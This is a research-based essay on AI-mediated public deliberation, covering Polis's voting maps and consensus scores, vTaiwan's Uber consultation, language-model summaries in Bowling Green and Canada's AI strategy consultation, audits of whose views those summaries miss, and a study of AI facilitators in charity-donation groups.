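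New trials of other systems had mixed results. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared an AI mediator, a human mediator and no mediator in two-party disputes. The parties failed to settle in 47.3% of disputes with the AI, 58.0% with a human and 54.2% with no mediator. Each condition had only 50 to 59 disputes, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Negative emotion fell after the AI's messages but not after the human mediator's. In Google DeepMind's *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided real money between charities, and AI facilitation did not significantly improve consensus.

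*Habermolt* (2026) builds on the Habermas Machine by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, but it doesn't repeat the original tests. According to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, more than 1,200 residents of Camden, London, took part in the first phase of a trial on adult social care, a real policy question for their council. The trial is a useful test of whether people will take part when a decision depends on it, but it did not test the Habermas Machine. It used the platforms PSi and Remesh, according to New Local, one of the partners.

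Willingness to take part may be a particular problem for AI-mediated deliberation about superintelligence. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Losing those people might do little damage on most subjects, but here they would include many of the people most likely to oppose building superintelligence, and the group could reach agreement more easily without them.

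## How does Polis find agreement, and what do language models add?

In Polis, participants write the statements themselves and thousands can take part at once, whereas the Habermas Machine writes a text for a small group to endorse. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the method, which they helped develop, in *Polis*. The original version contains no language model, which may reassure people who distrust AI. The software uses only participants' votes, not the text of their statements, so the same code worked unchanged in Traditional Chinese.

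### From votes to a map

Organisers pose a question. Participants answer it in statements that should each express one opinion, and they vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. The developers left out reply threads so that individuals couldn't drag a conversation off topic. Anyone who objects to a statement has to vote against it or post a different one.

Polis keeps the votes in a table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An "agree" counts as +1, a "disagree" as −1 and a "pass" as 0. Most of the table is empty because few people vote on everything. Moats and Tseng's *Sorting a Public?* reports 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes in a 2015 conversation about Uber in Taiwan, which would fill about 14% of the cells. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven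 times.

To draw a table of votes with 196 columns as a map, Polis reduces it to two dimensions using principal components analysis, which finds the patterns that account for the most variation in the votes. Suppose people who agree that Uber drivers are safer than taxi drivers usually disagree that Uber threatens public safety. The two columns then contain much of the same information, so one axis from pro-Uber to anti-Uber can represent both. The second axis captures the largest remaining difference. In the Taiwanese conversation, the first axis accounted for 22% of the variation and the second, which seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation, for 6.2%. The map therefore left out about 72% of the variation in how people voted.

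Filling gaps with averages also makes people who vote on few statements look like moderates. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. This doubles the distance for someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements. The developers admit that their treatment of missing votes is somewhat ad hoc.

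The last step is K-means clustering, which divides the participants into a given number of groups so that each person is close to the centre of their own group. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number that gives the tightest, best-separated groups. The display changes only after a new number has come out best four times in a row. Organisers can show participants the map as they vote or hide it in case it influences them.

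### The consensus score

For each statement, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree:

estimated share agreeing = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. The result is the group-informed consensus, which is high only when every opinion group tends to agree. (The 2021 paper calls it "group-aware" consensus.)

Suppose 100 people discuss superintelligence, the software finds groups of 80 and 20, and everybody votes on two statements. Statement X is "Companies should stop all work on superintelligence." Statement Y is "Independent scientists should test the most capable models before release."

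| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Overall support | Consensus score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 76 | 4 | 80% | 77/82 × 5/22 = 0.21 |
| Y | 52 | 13 | 65% | 53/82 × 14/22 = 0.41 |

X has more supporters, but Y scores almost twice as high because near-unanimous support among the 80 can't make up for opposition from most of the 20. The multiplication works like the Bernoulli–Nash rule in Bakker and colleagues' system, except that it applies to groups instead of individuals.

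This protects minorities but somewhat weakens political equality, because one more "agree" vote adds 1/22 to the smaller group's share but only 1/82 to the larger group's. Y is the better candidate for common ground, but 35 of the 100 people didn't agree with it. The score ranks statements against each other, so the top one may still fall well short of what most people would call consensus.

The added 1 and 2 in the formula stop a handful of votes from producing a share of 0% or 100%. They also mean that a statement nobody has voted on gets one half from each group and scores 0.25, which is higher than X. If one person from each group then agrees with it, it scores 0.44 and overtakes Y. Readers of a list of consensus statements therefore need to know how many votes each one received.

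The number of groups matters even more. The next table keeps every vote the same and changes only how the software divides the 100 people. In the last row, the software splits the group of 80 into four groups of 20 that support each statement at the same rate.

| Groups | Score for X | Score for Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One group of 100 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Five groups of 20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

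With five groups, X wins again, because its 95% support in four of them lowers its score only a little, while Y loses more than a third of its score with each extra group. Real clusters wouldn't divide so evenly, because the software separates people who vote differently. But a sponsor who reports that a statement "won" on this measure should also report how many groups there were and whether it would still win with a different number.

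### Where human choices enter

The developers warn organisers against leading questions such as "Should we ban all guns?" By the same standard, "What should happen with superintelligence?" would be a better question than "Should we ban superintelligence?" The Taiwanese organisers asked whether UberX, Uber's service using private cars, needed to follow the same laws as taxi and car-rental companies. Moats and Tseng argue that this yes-or-no question already made two opposing camps likely.

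Organisers usually also write the first statements, known as seeds, so that early arrivals have something to vote on. Seeds can have a large influence because, on average, around 90% of participants vote without ever posting a statement. In Taiwan, a moderator posted the first ten. Small and colleagues present the agreement on liability insurance for Uber as a consensus that emerged from the conversation, but the moderator had already posted a seed proposing that insurance should cover Uber drivers. The agreement may have been real, but the organisers had helped to put the subject on the agenda.

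Moderators then decide which statements stay. In the Uber conversation, they removed statements they found unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, leaving 98 of nearly 200. Moats and Tseng describe how the moderator deleted four early statements, possibly for length. Most of the four attacked the government for failing to stop an illegal business. A shorter version, probably written by the moderator, called for Uber's suspension and added that citizens needn't give their opinions on the matter. It received more "disagree" votes than any other statement.

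The developers have since become warier of moderation. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023), they report seeing moderators remove reasonable statements that challenged the assumptions behind a question, and they now think moderators should remove only abuse. In a conversation about how to regulate superintelligence, for example, a hurried moderator might consider "Companies should stop building it while we discuss this" off topic.

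Who takes part depends on how organisers invite people. The Taiwanese organisers approached taxi and Uber drivers and bought Facebook advertisements to reach a wider mix of people. They did not draw a random sample, so the percentages don't estimate national opinion. The page that hosted the conversation, *UberX 自用車載客*, explained to participants that the aim was to find diverse groups and shared opinions, not to count heads.

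The groups were unstable at first. Moats and Tseng, who had daily data, found four groups on the first day of official voting, three on the second and two by the third. The final two looked like supporters and opponents of Uber. But when Moats and Tseng redrew the votes as a network, they found many statements with support from both groups, and some of the "anti-Uber" statements were about long-standing problems in the taxi trade. They acknowledge that their network, which used only "agree" votes, may have made the two sides look closer than they were.

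Polis has since gained another component that depends on its designers' judgment. Small and colleagues describe a formula for choosing which statement a participant sees next:

priority = [share agreeing × (1 − share passing) × (1 + extremity) × (1 + 2^(3 − n/5))]²

Extremity measures how much a statement helps to place people on the map, and n is the number of votes it has received. The last term is 9 for a new statement and falls to 2 after 15 votes, so new statements are more likely to be shown. Because of the squaring, a statement with 80% agreement is 16 times as likely to appear as one with 20%, other things being equal. The extremity term makes divisive statements somewhat more likely to appear, but it does little for an unpopular idea that doesn't belong to either camp, which might be worth hearing on a new subject such as superintelligence.

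### Why vague statements do well

The score rewards agreement regardless of what people agree on. In the Uber conversation, the two groups disagreed about whether taxi drivers have bad manners and whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated, but they agreed that the quality of taxi services could improve and that regulation should be fair. A taxi driver might take "fair" to mean the same licence for everybody, while an Uber driver might take it to mean no special protection for taxis, so both could click "agree".

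Dong and colleagues found that the Habermas Machine's statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings because they were vague. Polis wouldn't detect this effect, because it has only one "agree" option. A lukewarm vote for "AI should benefit everyone" counts as much as a passionate vote for a licensing law, and the first statement would probably get "agree" votes from every group. Small and colleagues planned to let participants mark statements as important to them, which would help separate statements people care about from ones they merely don't mind.

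But statements with wide support can be specific. Both groups in Taiwan wanted Uber drivers to carry liability insurance that covered passengers, and a government can write that into a regulation. If a result is vague, an organiser can post more precise versions and see which still have support in every group. On superintelligence, that might mean following "AI should be safe" with statements about who should test it and what should happen if it fails.

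### What happened in Taiwan

The Uber conversation was part of a consultation process called vTaiwan. The government set up vTaiwan with g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, after the Sunflower protest movement accused the government of making decisions paternalistically. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, calls the Uber case vTaiwan's first test. Organisers used the Polis results to set the agenda for a face-to-face meeting, and the government was then supposed to turn the conclusions into law.

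At that meeting, on 27 August 2015, a transport ministry official said he had come to listen as well as to give the official position, according to a transcript on archive.tw (2015). Audrey Tang, who worked on the process and later became Taiwan's digital minister, recalled in another transcript on archive.tw that the organisers presented the points of consensus and asked each party whether it would compromise. Uber eventually agreed to give the government its insurance terms. The taxi fleets offered to launch a new class of taxi to compete with Uber if pricing rules changed, and the transport minister accepted.

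But the dispute continued for years. The ministry was already fighting Uber in court, and in November 2015 a court ruled that the ministry couldn't ban the company outright, as FPRI's *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017) reports. In December 2016 the legislature raised the maximum fine to T$25 million. Uber complained of "a rushed decision, taken without consultation" (Fortune, 2016), although the consultation on Uber had taken place 16 months earlier.

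Uber suspended its service in February 2017 and returned in April under new rules. The main rules, according to *Navigating Ride-Sharing Regulations* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2019), required drivers to pass a background check, hold a professional licence, buy commercial insurance that covered passengers, and work through a car-rental company. Two years later the ministry moved to change the rules on rental cars, and Uber attacked the move in *A Failure In Due Process*. Tang later said, in a transcript on archive.tw, that Uber now operates as a registered taxi fleet, and that ordinary taxis no longer have to be yellow and can raise their prices when demand is high.

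Some of these rules closely match what the participants agreed on, especially the passenger insurance rule. Moats and Tseng, who criticise the process in other respects, accept that its consensus led the ministry to revise several regulations. But lawsuits, fines and a two-month suspension also put pressure on Uber, and nobody knows how different the rules would have been without Polis. The consultation seems to have influenced the content of the regulations, but it clearly did not persuade the two sides to stop fighting.

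People disagree more about whether vTaiwan succeeded as an institution. g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* claims that 26 cases had gone through the process by February 2018 and that 80% of them, about 21, led to decisive government action. The figure is self-reported, and the same page says the Uber conversation had more than 4,000 participants, over twice as many as Moats and Tseng count.

Taiwan Insight's *Let's Stop Calling Taiwan a "Digital Democracy"* (2022) accepts the Uber result but finds few similar successes afterwards. Beth Noveck, an early admirer of vTaiwan, writes in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* that its early success didn't lead to lasting public participation in policymaking. She quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, who said the platform hadn't played a part in any major decision since 2018. He said that because there was no duty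 to adopt its recommendations, "legislators don't take it seriously".

Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, adds that the government can refuse to discuss a subject on vTaiwan and that the process favours educated people who are comfortable with technology. By 2025 volunteers were running vTaiwan without direct government support, according to a case study by the organisation People Powered, quoted in *vTaiwanは2025年現在は政府支援を受けていない* (2025). Polis did become part of Join, a government participation platform with many more users than vTaiwan.

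It is fair to call vTaiwan a failure for its lack of power over legislators, but that isn't evidence that the software maps opinion badly. For a decision on superintelligence, that power would matter at least as much as an accurate map of opinion. Taiwan's transport ministry could summon Uber to a meeting and change the rules it operated under, but the companies trying to build superintelligence answer to several governments, and most of the people superintelligence could affect live under none of them.

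### What language models add

A large Polis conversation produces more material than most officials can use. The automatic report lists representative statements and points of consensus, but an expert needs dozens of hours to turn it into something a mayor could read. In their 2023 paper, Small and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of this work. Three of the nine authors worked at Anthropic. Most of the experiments used the company's model, Claude, on a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which about 2,000 of the town's 65,000 residents took part.

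Finding topics was the easiest task. Claude sorted the statements under headings such as transport and housing, and the result matched what the researchers expected from their own analysis. They saw this as the safest use because a person can quickly correct a wrong label. Topics could also help with duplicate statements. Polis currently gives subjects with many similar statements more weight on the map, which organised participants could exploit. But duplicates are hard to detect because the numerical representations that language software uses to compare texts were almost identical for a statement and its opposite. Software could therefore mistake "build superintelligence" and "don't build superintelligence" for the same opinion.

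Claude's first summaries were less useful. In one, Claude wrote that a group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", which left unclear which side the group was on. The researchers then had to feed in the statements in batches. A later version of Claude could read the whole conversation at once, and its summaries were more detailed and much clearer about what each group thought. The researchers still wanted people to check the summaries, because models can invent details or give one side more emphasis. They proposed showing each group the summary of its own views, and using a model to score how well the summary represented each statement, so that a human editor could start with the statements that scored lowest.

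The researchers also asked Claude to draft statements that might bring the groups together. One was "we all want a safe, supportive and thriving community". Hardly anyone could disagree with that, but a mayor would learn nothing from it. The researchers thought the drafts had the typical tone of real consensus statements, which suggests that real ones can be vague too. Nobody voted on the drafts, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have found agreement faster than residents' statements.

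When a language model drafts statements, people should know which ones it wrote, but knowing may change how they vote. The researchers suggest revealing each statement's author immediately after a person votes on it, or announcing that the conversation contains some AI-written statements and identifying them at the end. They leave open what share of the statements a model should be allowed to write.

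The researchers gave a language model part of a participant's voting record and had it predict whether that person would agree with another statement. Its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that when it gave a 90% chance of agreement, people agreed about 90% of the time. In most cases its confidence was at least 90%. More than 90% of the vote table can be empty in a large conversation, and predictions like these could fill the gaps much better than averages do.

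A model that is well calibrated overall can still predict some people's votes badly. Small and colleagues warn that it may misrepresent people whose opinions don't fit the usual ideological pattern, such as someone who wants AI to develop medicines as fast as possible and also a permanent ban on superintelligence. An organiser could at least publish the real and predicted votes separately.

The researchers worry more that organisers will stop asking people at all. They reject replacing participants with simulations on ethical and practical grounds, and think it would be "catastrophic" for deliberation at scale. A sponsor in a hurry would be strongly tempted to do it, since simulating ten million opinions about superintelligence is much cheaper than giving ten million people time to form their own.

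Finally, the researchers measured Claude's leanings by having it vote on the Bowling Green statements. Its votes differed from both groups' votes but were significantly closer to those of the more socially progressive group. This test is easy to repeat in any Polis conversation. Before a model summarises a debate about superintelligence, for instance, the organisers could publish its votes on the same statements. A model that votes like one group may still summarise both fairly, but readers would know where to look for errors.

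### Sensemaker in Bowling Green

Bowling Green later held a much larger consultation, *What Could BG Be?*, on the future of the town and the surrounding Warren County. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, worked on it with a local consultancy. It ran on Polis from 14 February to 17 March 2025, according to Apolitical. After it closed, Jigsaw's Sensemaker, which uses Google's Gemini model, sorted the ideas by theme, measured the agreement on each and produced a public report. This was Jigsaw's first large-scale use of the tool in a live consultation.

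The results site, *We Asked. You answered*, lists 7,890 residents and 1,034,868 votes, or about 131 votes each. There were 3,940 ideas to vote on, so about 97% of the table is empty. Doug Gorman, the county's chief executive, told the Bowling Green Daily News that redeveloping the riverfront received more than 80% positive feedback. He told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting might attract 23 people, 20 of them unhappy.

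Residents wrote the ideas and voted on them before Sensemaker processed anything, so the tool could distort the report but not the votes. Anyone who doubted the summary could check it against those votes. This is much safer than letting a model draft statements during a conversation, so it would also suit a first consultation on superintelligence.

The turnout was impressive for a consultation, but the participants selected themselves. Reports often describe them as one in ten residents of Bowling Green, although the project invited the whole county, which has more people. A national project called *We the People* tried to recruit a more representative group. Jigsaw set it up with the Napolitan Institute, as WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project* reports, and it recruited a total of about 2,500 Americans from every congressional district. The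 pollster Scott Rasmussen told PBS that his team chose them at random and made sure the sample matched the country in characteristics such as age, race and political party.

Most of the evidence that Sensemaker worked well comes from the company that makes it. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* claims that the tool saved an average of 28 days of analysis and writing, and reports that 83% of residents surveyed believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan for the town. That figure measures residents' confidence in the report, which could be high even if the report left out their neighbours' ideas.

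## Do AI summaries represent everyone who took part?

Suppose 100 people send a ministry their views on superintelligence. Sixty want independent testing before anyone builds it, 25 want companies to build it quickly, and 15 want a permanent ban. The ministry publishes a two-sentence summary: "Many respondents called for independent testing. Others stressed the benefits of moving quickly." Anyone who checked these sentences against the submissions would find that both are true, but a minister who read only the summary would not know that 15 people wanted a permanent ban.

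Checking a summary sentence by sentence shows only whether it contains anything false. To find out whether it leaves people out, someone has to read every submission and check that the summary reflects it. Organisers hoped to avoid that work by using AI, so researchers have tried to automate this check too.

### What DeliberationBank found

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built DeliberationBank, a dataset for measuring how well language models summarise public opinion. They collected written opinions from 3,000 Americans, 300 for each of ten questions on subjects such as tariffs, tipping and how AI had changed people's lives. Five language models summarised these opinions in batches of different sizes, producing 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions, read a summary, and rated from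 1 to 5 how well it represented their perspective. They also rated how informative and neutral it was and how much they would approve of policymakers using it.

Collecting human ratings is slow, so the researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict them. It was trained on the human ratings already collected, and it takes one person's opinion and a summary and predicts the four ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used it to test 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The best model averaged 0.62 across the four ratings and the worst 0.55. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, then levelled off at about 100.

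To study minority opinions, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on AI, and asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Those who said yes scored lower on representativeness than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, such as the argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, while randomly chosen opinions scored only 0.001 lower.

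One point on the original five-point rating equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, so the typical shortfall for unusual opinions is a bit under a third of a point, and the largest gap on tariffs is about two thirds of a point. These differences are modest but consistent, with an average shortfall between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model. An organiser who used a second model to check the first would therefore probably miss many of the same people.

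A model might also neglect opinions because of where they appear in a long list. Zhu and colleagues tested this with two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions and found no consistent effect, although their introduction lists order bias among the weaknesses they identified.

The main reason for caution is that the minority scores are predictions by DeliberationJudge, not ratings by the people concerned. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, which is much better than the 0.20 of the best general-purpose model but still moderate. If its training data included few unusual opinions, it may underestimate how well a summary represents them, and part of the gap would be the judge's error.

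### Canada's consultation on AI

The Canadian government has already used language models to summarise public views on AI. In October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) gave people 30 days to comment on the country's next AI strategy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the consultation, the largest in the ministry's history, received more than 64,600 answers to 26 questions from over 11,300 respondents. About 83% responded as individuals and the rest for organisations. Respondents chose to take part, and 35% of the 1,860 who named a sector worked in technology, so even a perfect summary would represent only the respondents, not Canadians in general.

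ISED analysed the answers with a survey tool and four language models: Command A from the Canadian company Cohere, GPT-5 nano from OpenAI, Claude Haiku from Anthropic and Gemini Flash from Google. The models identified common themes and sorted the answers by question, topic and sentiment. Human reviewers then checked and refined the analysis. ISED described the result as "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time", months faster than traditional methods.

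The models also supplied some of the wording. *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, an article on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, quotes ISED as saying it used their output in drafting the report, "with elements paraphrased or taken directly". The summaries therefore mix human and AI writing, and outsiders can't easily tell which model, if any, produced a given sentence. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also helped summarise what people thought about regulating those companies' own industry.

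The summary on safe AI and public trust is six sentences long. It begins "Public trust in AI hinges on transparency, accountability and robust governance", then covers certification, independent audits, ethical guidelines and public education. It also mentions concerns about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. The last sentence reports that many respondents were strongly sceptical of generative AI and demanded strict regulation. ISED therefore presented scepticism as a reason for stricter rules. The summary doesn't describe people who reject AI altogether or who doubt that any regulator could control the companies.

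The law professor Michael Geist criticised ISED's report in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026). In BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, a keyword count of the submissions suggested a divided public, and a spokesperson for the minister did not comment on how the government had weighted the responses. However, ISED's report says elsewhere that respondents were split between optimism and scepticism. ISED also published the full set of answers, which allowed others to check its work.

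### How an audit traces people through a summary

Sachit Mahajan of ETH Zurich used those answers to test a method he calls participatory provenance. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, examined two of the eight topics, education and public trust. He removed answers that were very short, in French, duplicated or off topic, which left 2,496 people on education and 2,757 on trust. The audit then has five steps:

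1. As in the Habermas Machine trials, a sentence encoder turns each person's answer, and each of the six sentences in the official summary, into numbers that reflect its meaning.
2. Each person receives a coverage score, which is the similarity between her answer and the closest of the six sentences.
3. If her score is more than one standard deviation below the average, she counts as "excluded".
4. The software groups answers with similar content, which shows what kinds of opinion have low coverage.
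5. Mahajan compares the official summary with alternatives, such as six answers picked at random.

The coverage score shows whether anything in the summary resembles a person's answer, but not whether each view gets a fair share of the space. Mahajan measures the balance between views with optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about the most efficient way to rearrange things. The method matches people's answers to summary sentences, giving each sentence an equal share of the answers. It chooses the matching with the lowest average squared difference in meaning between answers and sentences. The square root of that minimum is called the Wasserstein-2 distance, and it is small when the sentences are spread across opinions in the same proportions as the people.

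Suppose eight of ten people want to regulate AI and two reject it, and the distance between these views is 1. If all five sentences of a summary are about regulation, two of the ten views must move a distance of 1 to match the summary, so the average distance is 0.2. With four sentences about regulation and one about rejecting AI, the average distance is zero because the summary has the same proportions as the group.

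But the measure can also penalise a summary for including a minority. If a summary has room for only two sentences and gives one to each view, each sentence must be matched with half the participants. Three supporters of regulation are then matched with the "reject AI" sentence, which gives an average distance of 0.3. Two sentences about regulation would give a better score of 0.2, even though they leave two people out completely. The coverage score would favour the summary that mentioned both views, so an auditor needs to report both measures.

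### Who the Canadian summaries missed

The official summaries did worse than the average random selection on both measures. A good summary has high coverage and a low transport distance.

| Summary | Coverage, education | Coverage, trust | Distance, education | Distance, trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official | 0.514 | 0.533 | 0.706 | 0.684 |
| Six random answers (average) | 0.565 | 0.579 | 0.671 | 0.665 |
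| Answers selected to minimise distance | – | – | 0.594 | 0.580 |

Coverage was 9.1% lower than the random baseline for education and 8.0% lower for trust. Each gap is about two standard deviations of the random draws, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The evidence from transport distance is weaker, because the official summary on trust was less than one standard deviation worse than the random average, and many random selections would have done just as badly.

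The random answers may also have an unfair advantage. People responding to a consultation tend to write like each other, while an official summary uses short, formal sentences, and software that compares meaning may partly measure this difference in style. Mahajan describes a control in which he restyled the official summary, but doesn't report its result with the other baselines.

By Mahajan's definition, the summaries excluded 16.9% of people on education and 15.3% on trust. These two figures reveal almost nothing about the quality of the summaries. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of people will always be more than one standard deviation below the average, even when the summary is excellent. It is much more informative to see which people they were:

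| Topic | Group of similar answers | People | Excluded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
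| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that exclusion is concentrated among critics of AI, and calls the pattern "unambiguous". The pattern is clear for the groups at the extremes, but it has exceptions. The summary covered nearly everyone in the group that was sceptical about AI in education. Half the people who wanted trust through transparency and regulation counted as excluded, although the official summary begins with transparency.

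The length of the answers may explain part of this. The shortest fifth scored about 0.04 lower than the rest, after Mahajan controlled for other features of the writing. Someone who writes only "I don't trust any of it" gives the software little to match, even if the summary mentions distrust. Among the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, those excluded on one had 6.65 times the odds of being excluded on the other. This also suggests that how people write affects their scores.

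Mahajan treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion. In his example, a summary turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement". The two phrases are only moderately similar, but most people would accept the second as a more general version of the first.

Mahajan is less cautious about a comparison of key phrases. About 77% of the key phrases in the education summary also appeared in the public's answers, but only 13% of the public's phrases appeared in the summary. For trust, the figures were 83% and 18%. He considers this "inconsistent with good-faith compression". But he extracted more than 2,200 different phrases from the public's answers on each topic and only 30 from each summary, so even a six-sentence summary written in good faith would have to leave out most of the public's phrases.

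I think the framing of the consultation also matters here.

ISED asked how to make AI adoption safe and trustworthy, so the answer "don't adopt it" is of little use to an official drafting a strategy. In a consultation on superintelligence, that answer would be one of the main positions the government needed to count.

### Guaranteeing large groups a statement

An audit can show afterwards that a group is missing. Generative social choice, a method Fish and colleagues developed, is meant to prevent the omission. It uses GPT-4 both to write new statements and to predict how much each participant would support them (Lazar and Manuali, 2024, *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*). It produces a slate of statements rather than a single text that everyone has to share.

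If n people took part and the slate has k statements, a group of at least n/k people is large enough to deserve a statement. The slate is guaranteed not to leave such a group out entirely if all its members would support the same statement to a given degree.

Suppose 100 people discuss superintelligence and the slate has five statements, so a group of 20 is large enough to deserve one. Sixty want to delay superintelligence until scientists can show that it is safe, 20 want a permanent ban and 20 want to build it now. If the organisers published the five most popular statements, all five might be versions of "delay". One way to meet the guarantee is to find a statement that 20 people strongly support, set those people aside, and repeat with everyone who remains. This would produce three statements for delay, one for a ban and one for building now.

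If only 15 people wanted a ban, the guarantee would not cover them with a slate of five statements, though it would with a slate of seven. Even when a group is covered, satisfying just one of its members can be enough to meet the guarantee. The guarantee also depends on the model's predictions about what people would support. In a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

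The Canadian figures show how much a summary's length matters. With 2,757 people and six sentences on trust, a group would need 460 members to deserve a sentence. The 193 people in the "distrust" group would be too few. Together with the 321 who rejected AI they would qualify, but only if one sentence could express what both groups thought. For the 193 to qualify alone, the summary would need 15 sentences on trust, which is still less than a page.

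### Human moderators against algorithms

Ariel Procaccia, one of the researchers behind generative social choice, later helped test the same idea on real deliberations. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 sessions of deliberative polls in which participants proposed questions for a panel of experts. Each session had time for only seven to 11 questions, so a human moderator had to choose which ones to ask.

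The researchers scored each selection by finding the largest group whose members would all have been better served by the same unasked question. They divided the size of this group by n/k, where n is the number of people who submitted questions and k is the number of questions answered, because a group of n/k people is large enough to deserve one question. In one session, 50 people submitted questions and the panel answered seven, so a group needed about 7.1 people to deserve a question. The largest group that would have been better served by the same unasked question had 12 people, which gives a score of 12 ÷ (50/7), or 1.68. A score below 1 means that no group large enough to deserve a question would have been better served by the same unasked one.

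They compared the moderators' choices with random selections, with questions written by GPT-4o, and with an optimiser that searched the participants' own questions for the most representative set. Averaging their results over the 12 sessions gives:

| Who chose the questions | Average score | Sessions scoring above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random selection | 1.25 | 12 |
| Human moderator | 1.10 | 6 |
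| GPT-4o (average of 100 attempts) | 0.82 | 3 |
| Optimiser using participants' questions | 0.37 | 0 |

GPT-4o's average attempt was more representative than the moderator's selection in 10 of the 12 sessions, though in some the difference was tiny. In three sessions, the moderator's selection was less representative than a random one. The optimiser did best, and it kept people's own words, which participants may find easier to trust, but it can be too slow for large live events.

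The comparison is a little unfair to the moderators. The researchers had no record of which questions people would have liked, so they scored the selections by assuming that each person preferred questions similar to her own. The optimiser worked directly to improve this score, but the moderators didn't know about it and may have picked a question because it was clear or because the experts could answer it well.

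### Are human analysts any better?

Civil servants also left things out when they summarised consultation responses before governments had language models. Lazar and Manuali think it plausible that civil servants' analysis is "lossy and biased", because people can't reliably process very large amounts of text. An analyst who has read 3,000 submissions in a fortnight may well remember the vivid ones and the ones that fit the minister's plans. Human moderators can remove views too, as when the moderator of Taiwan's Polis conversation on Uber deleted early criticism of the government.

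AI did better than people in the question-selection audit, but choosing eight questions for a panel is a different job from summarising thousands of submissions. Neither DeliberationBank nor the Canadian audit included summaries written entirely by people. Mahajan blames the omissions in Canada on the way language models summarise, but civil servants edited the text and might have left out the same groups without AI. In the Habermas Machine trials, an independent panel saw no clear difference in how well the machine and amateur human mediators included the minority's view. This evidence doesn't show whether a ministry that replaces its analysts with AI will represent dissenters better or worse.

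Researchers could test this directly by giving the same 2,757 Canadian answers about trust to a team of experienced analysts and to several language models, and asking each for a six-sentence summary. They could then show the summaries to people who share the views in those answers, without saying who wrote each one, and ask whether it included their view. Doing this separately for people who reject AI would show whether the low coverage scores reflect real omissions, and whether human analysts make fewer of them.

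## Can a mediator change what a group decides without anyone noticing?

An unbalanced summary can do more damage while a group is still talking, because members respond to the points the mediator has picked out, and its emphasis can influence their decision. That would be steering, a change in a group's outcome caused by the mediator rather than by the participants' own reasons. Steering doesn't have to be deliberate. Google DeepMind researchers found signs of it in an experiment where nobody was trying to influence the result.

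### Dividing $7,200 between nine charities

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, 879 participants in groups of three decided how to split $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. Each group completed three rounds and considered three of the charities in each. Members privately proposed a split, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then privately chose again. Groups whose members' final choices were closer together got more weight in the payout.

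In the first study, 204 people tried three AI facilitators: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. All three had the same brief instruction to help the group agree on exact percentages. The second study, with 675 people, used only Gemini. Each group had one round with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, one with a facilitator that stepped in when it detected a problem (such as one person dominating, or everyone agreeing too quickly), and one with no facilitator at all. The second study produced these averages:

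| | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Problem-spotting facilitator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in consensus score (0–100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus. More than half of the groups without a facilitator reached the maximum score, which left little room for an increase.

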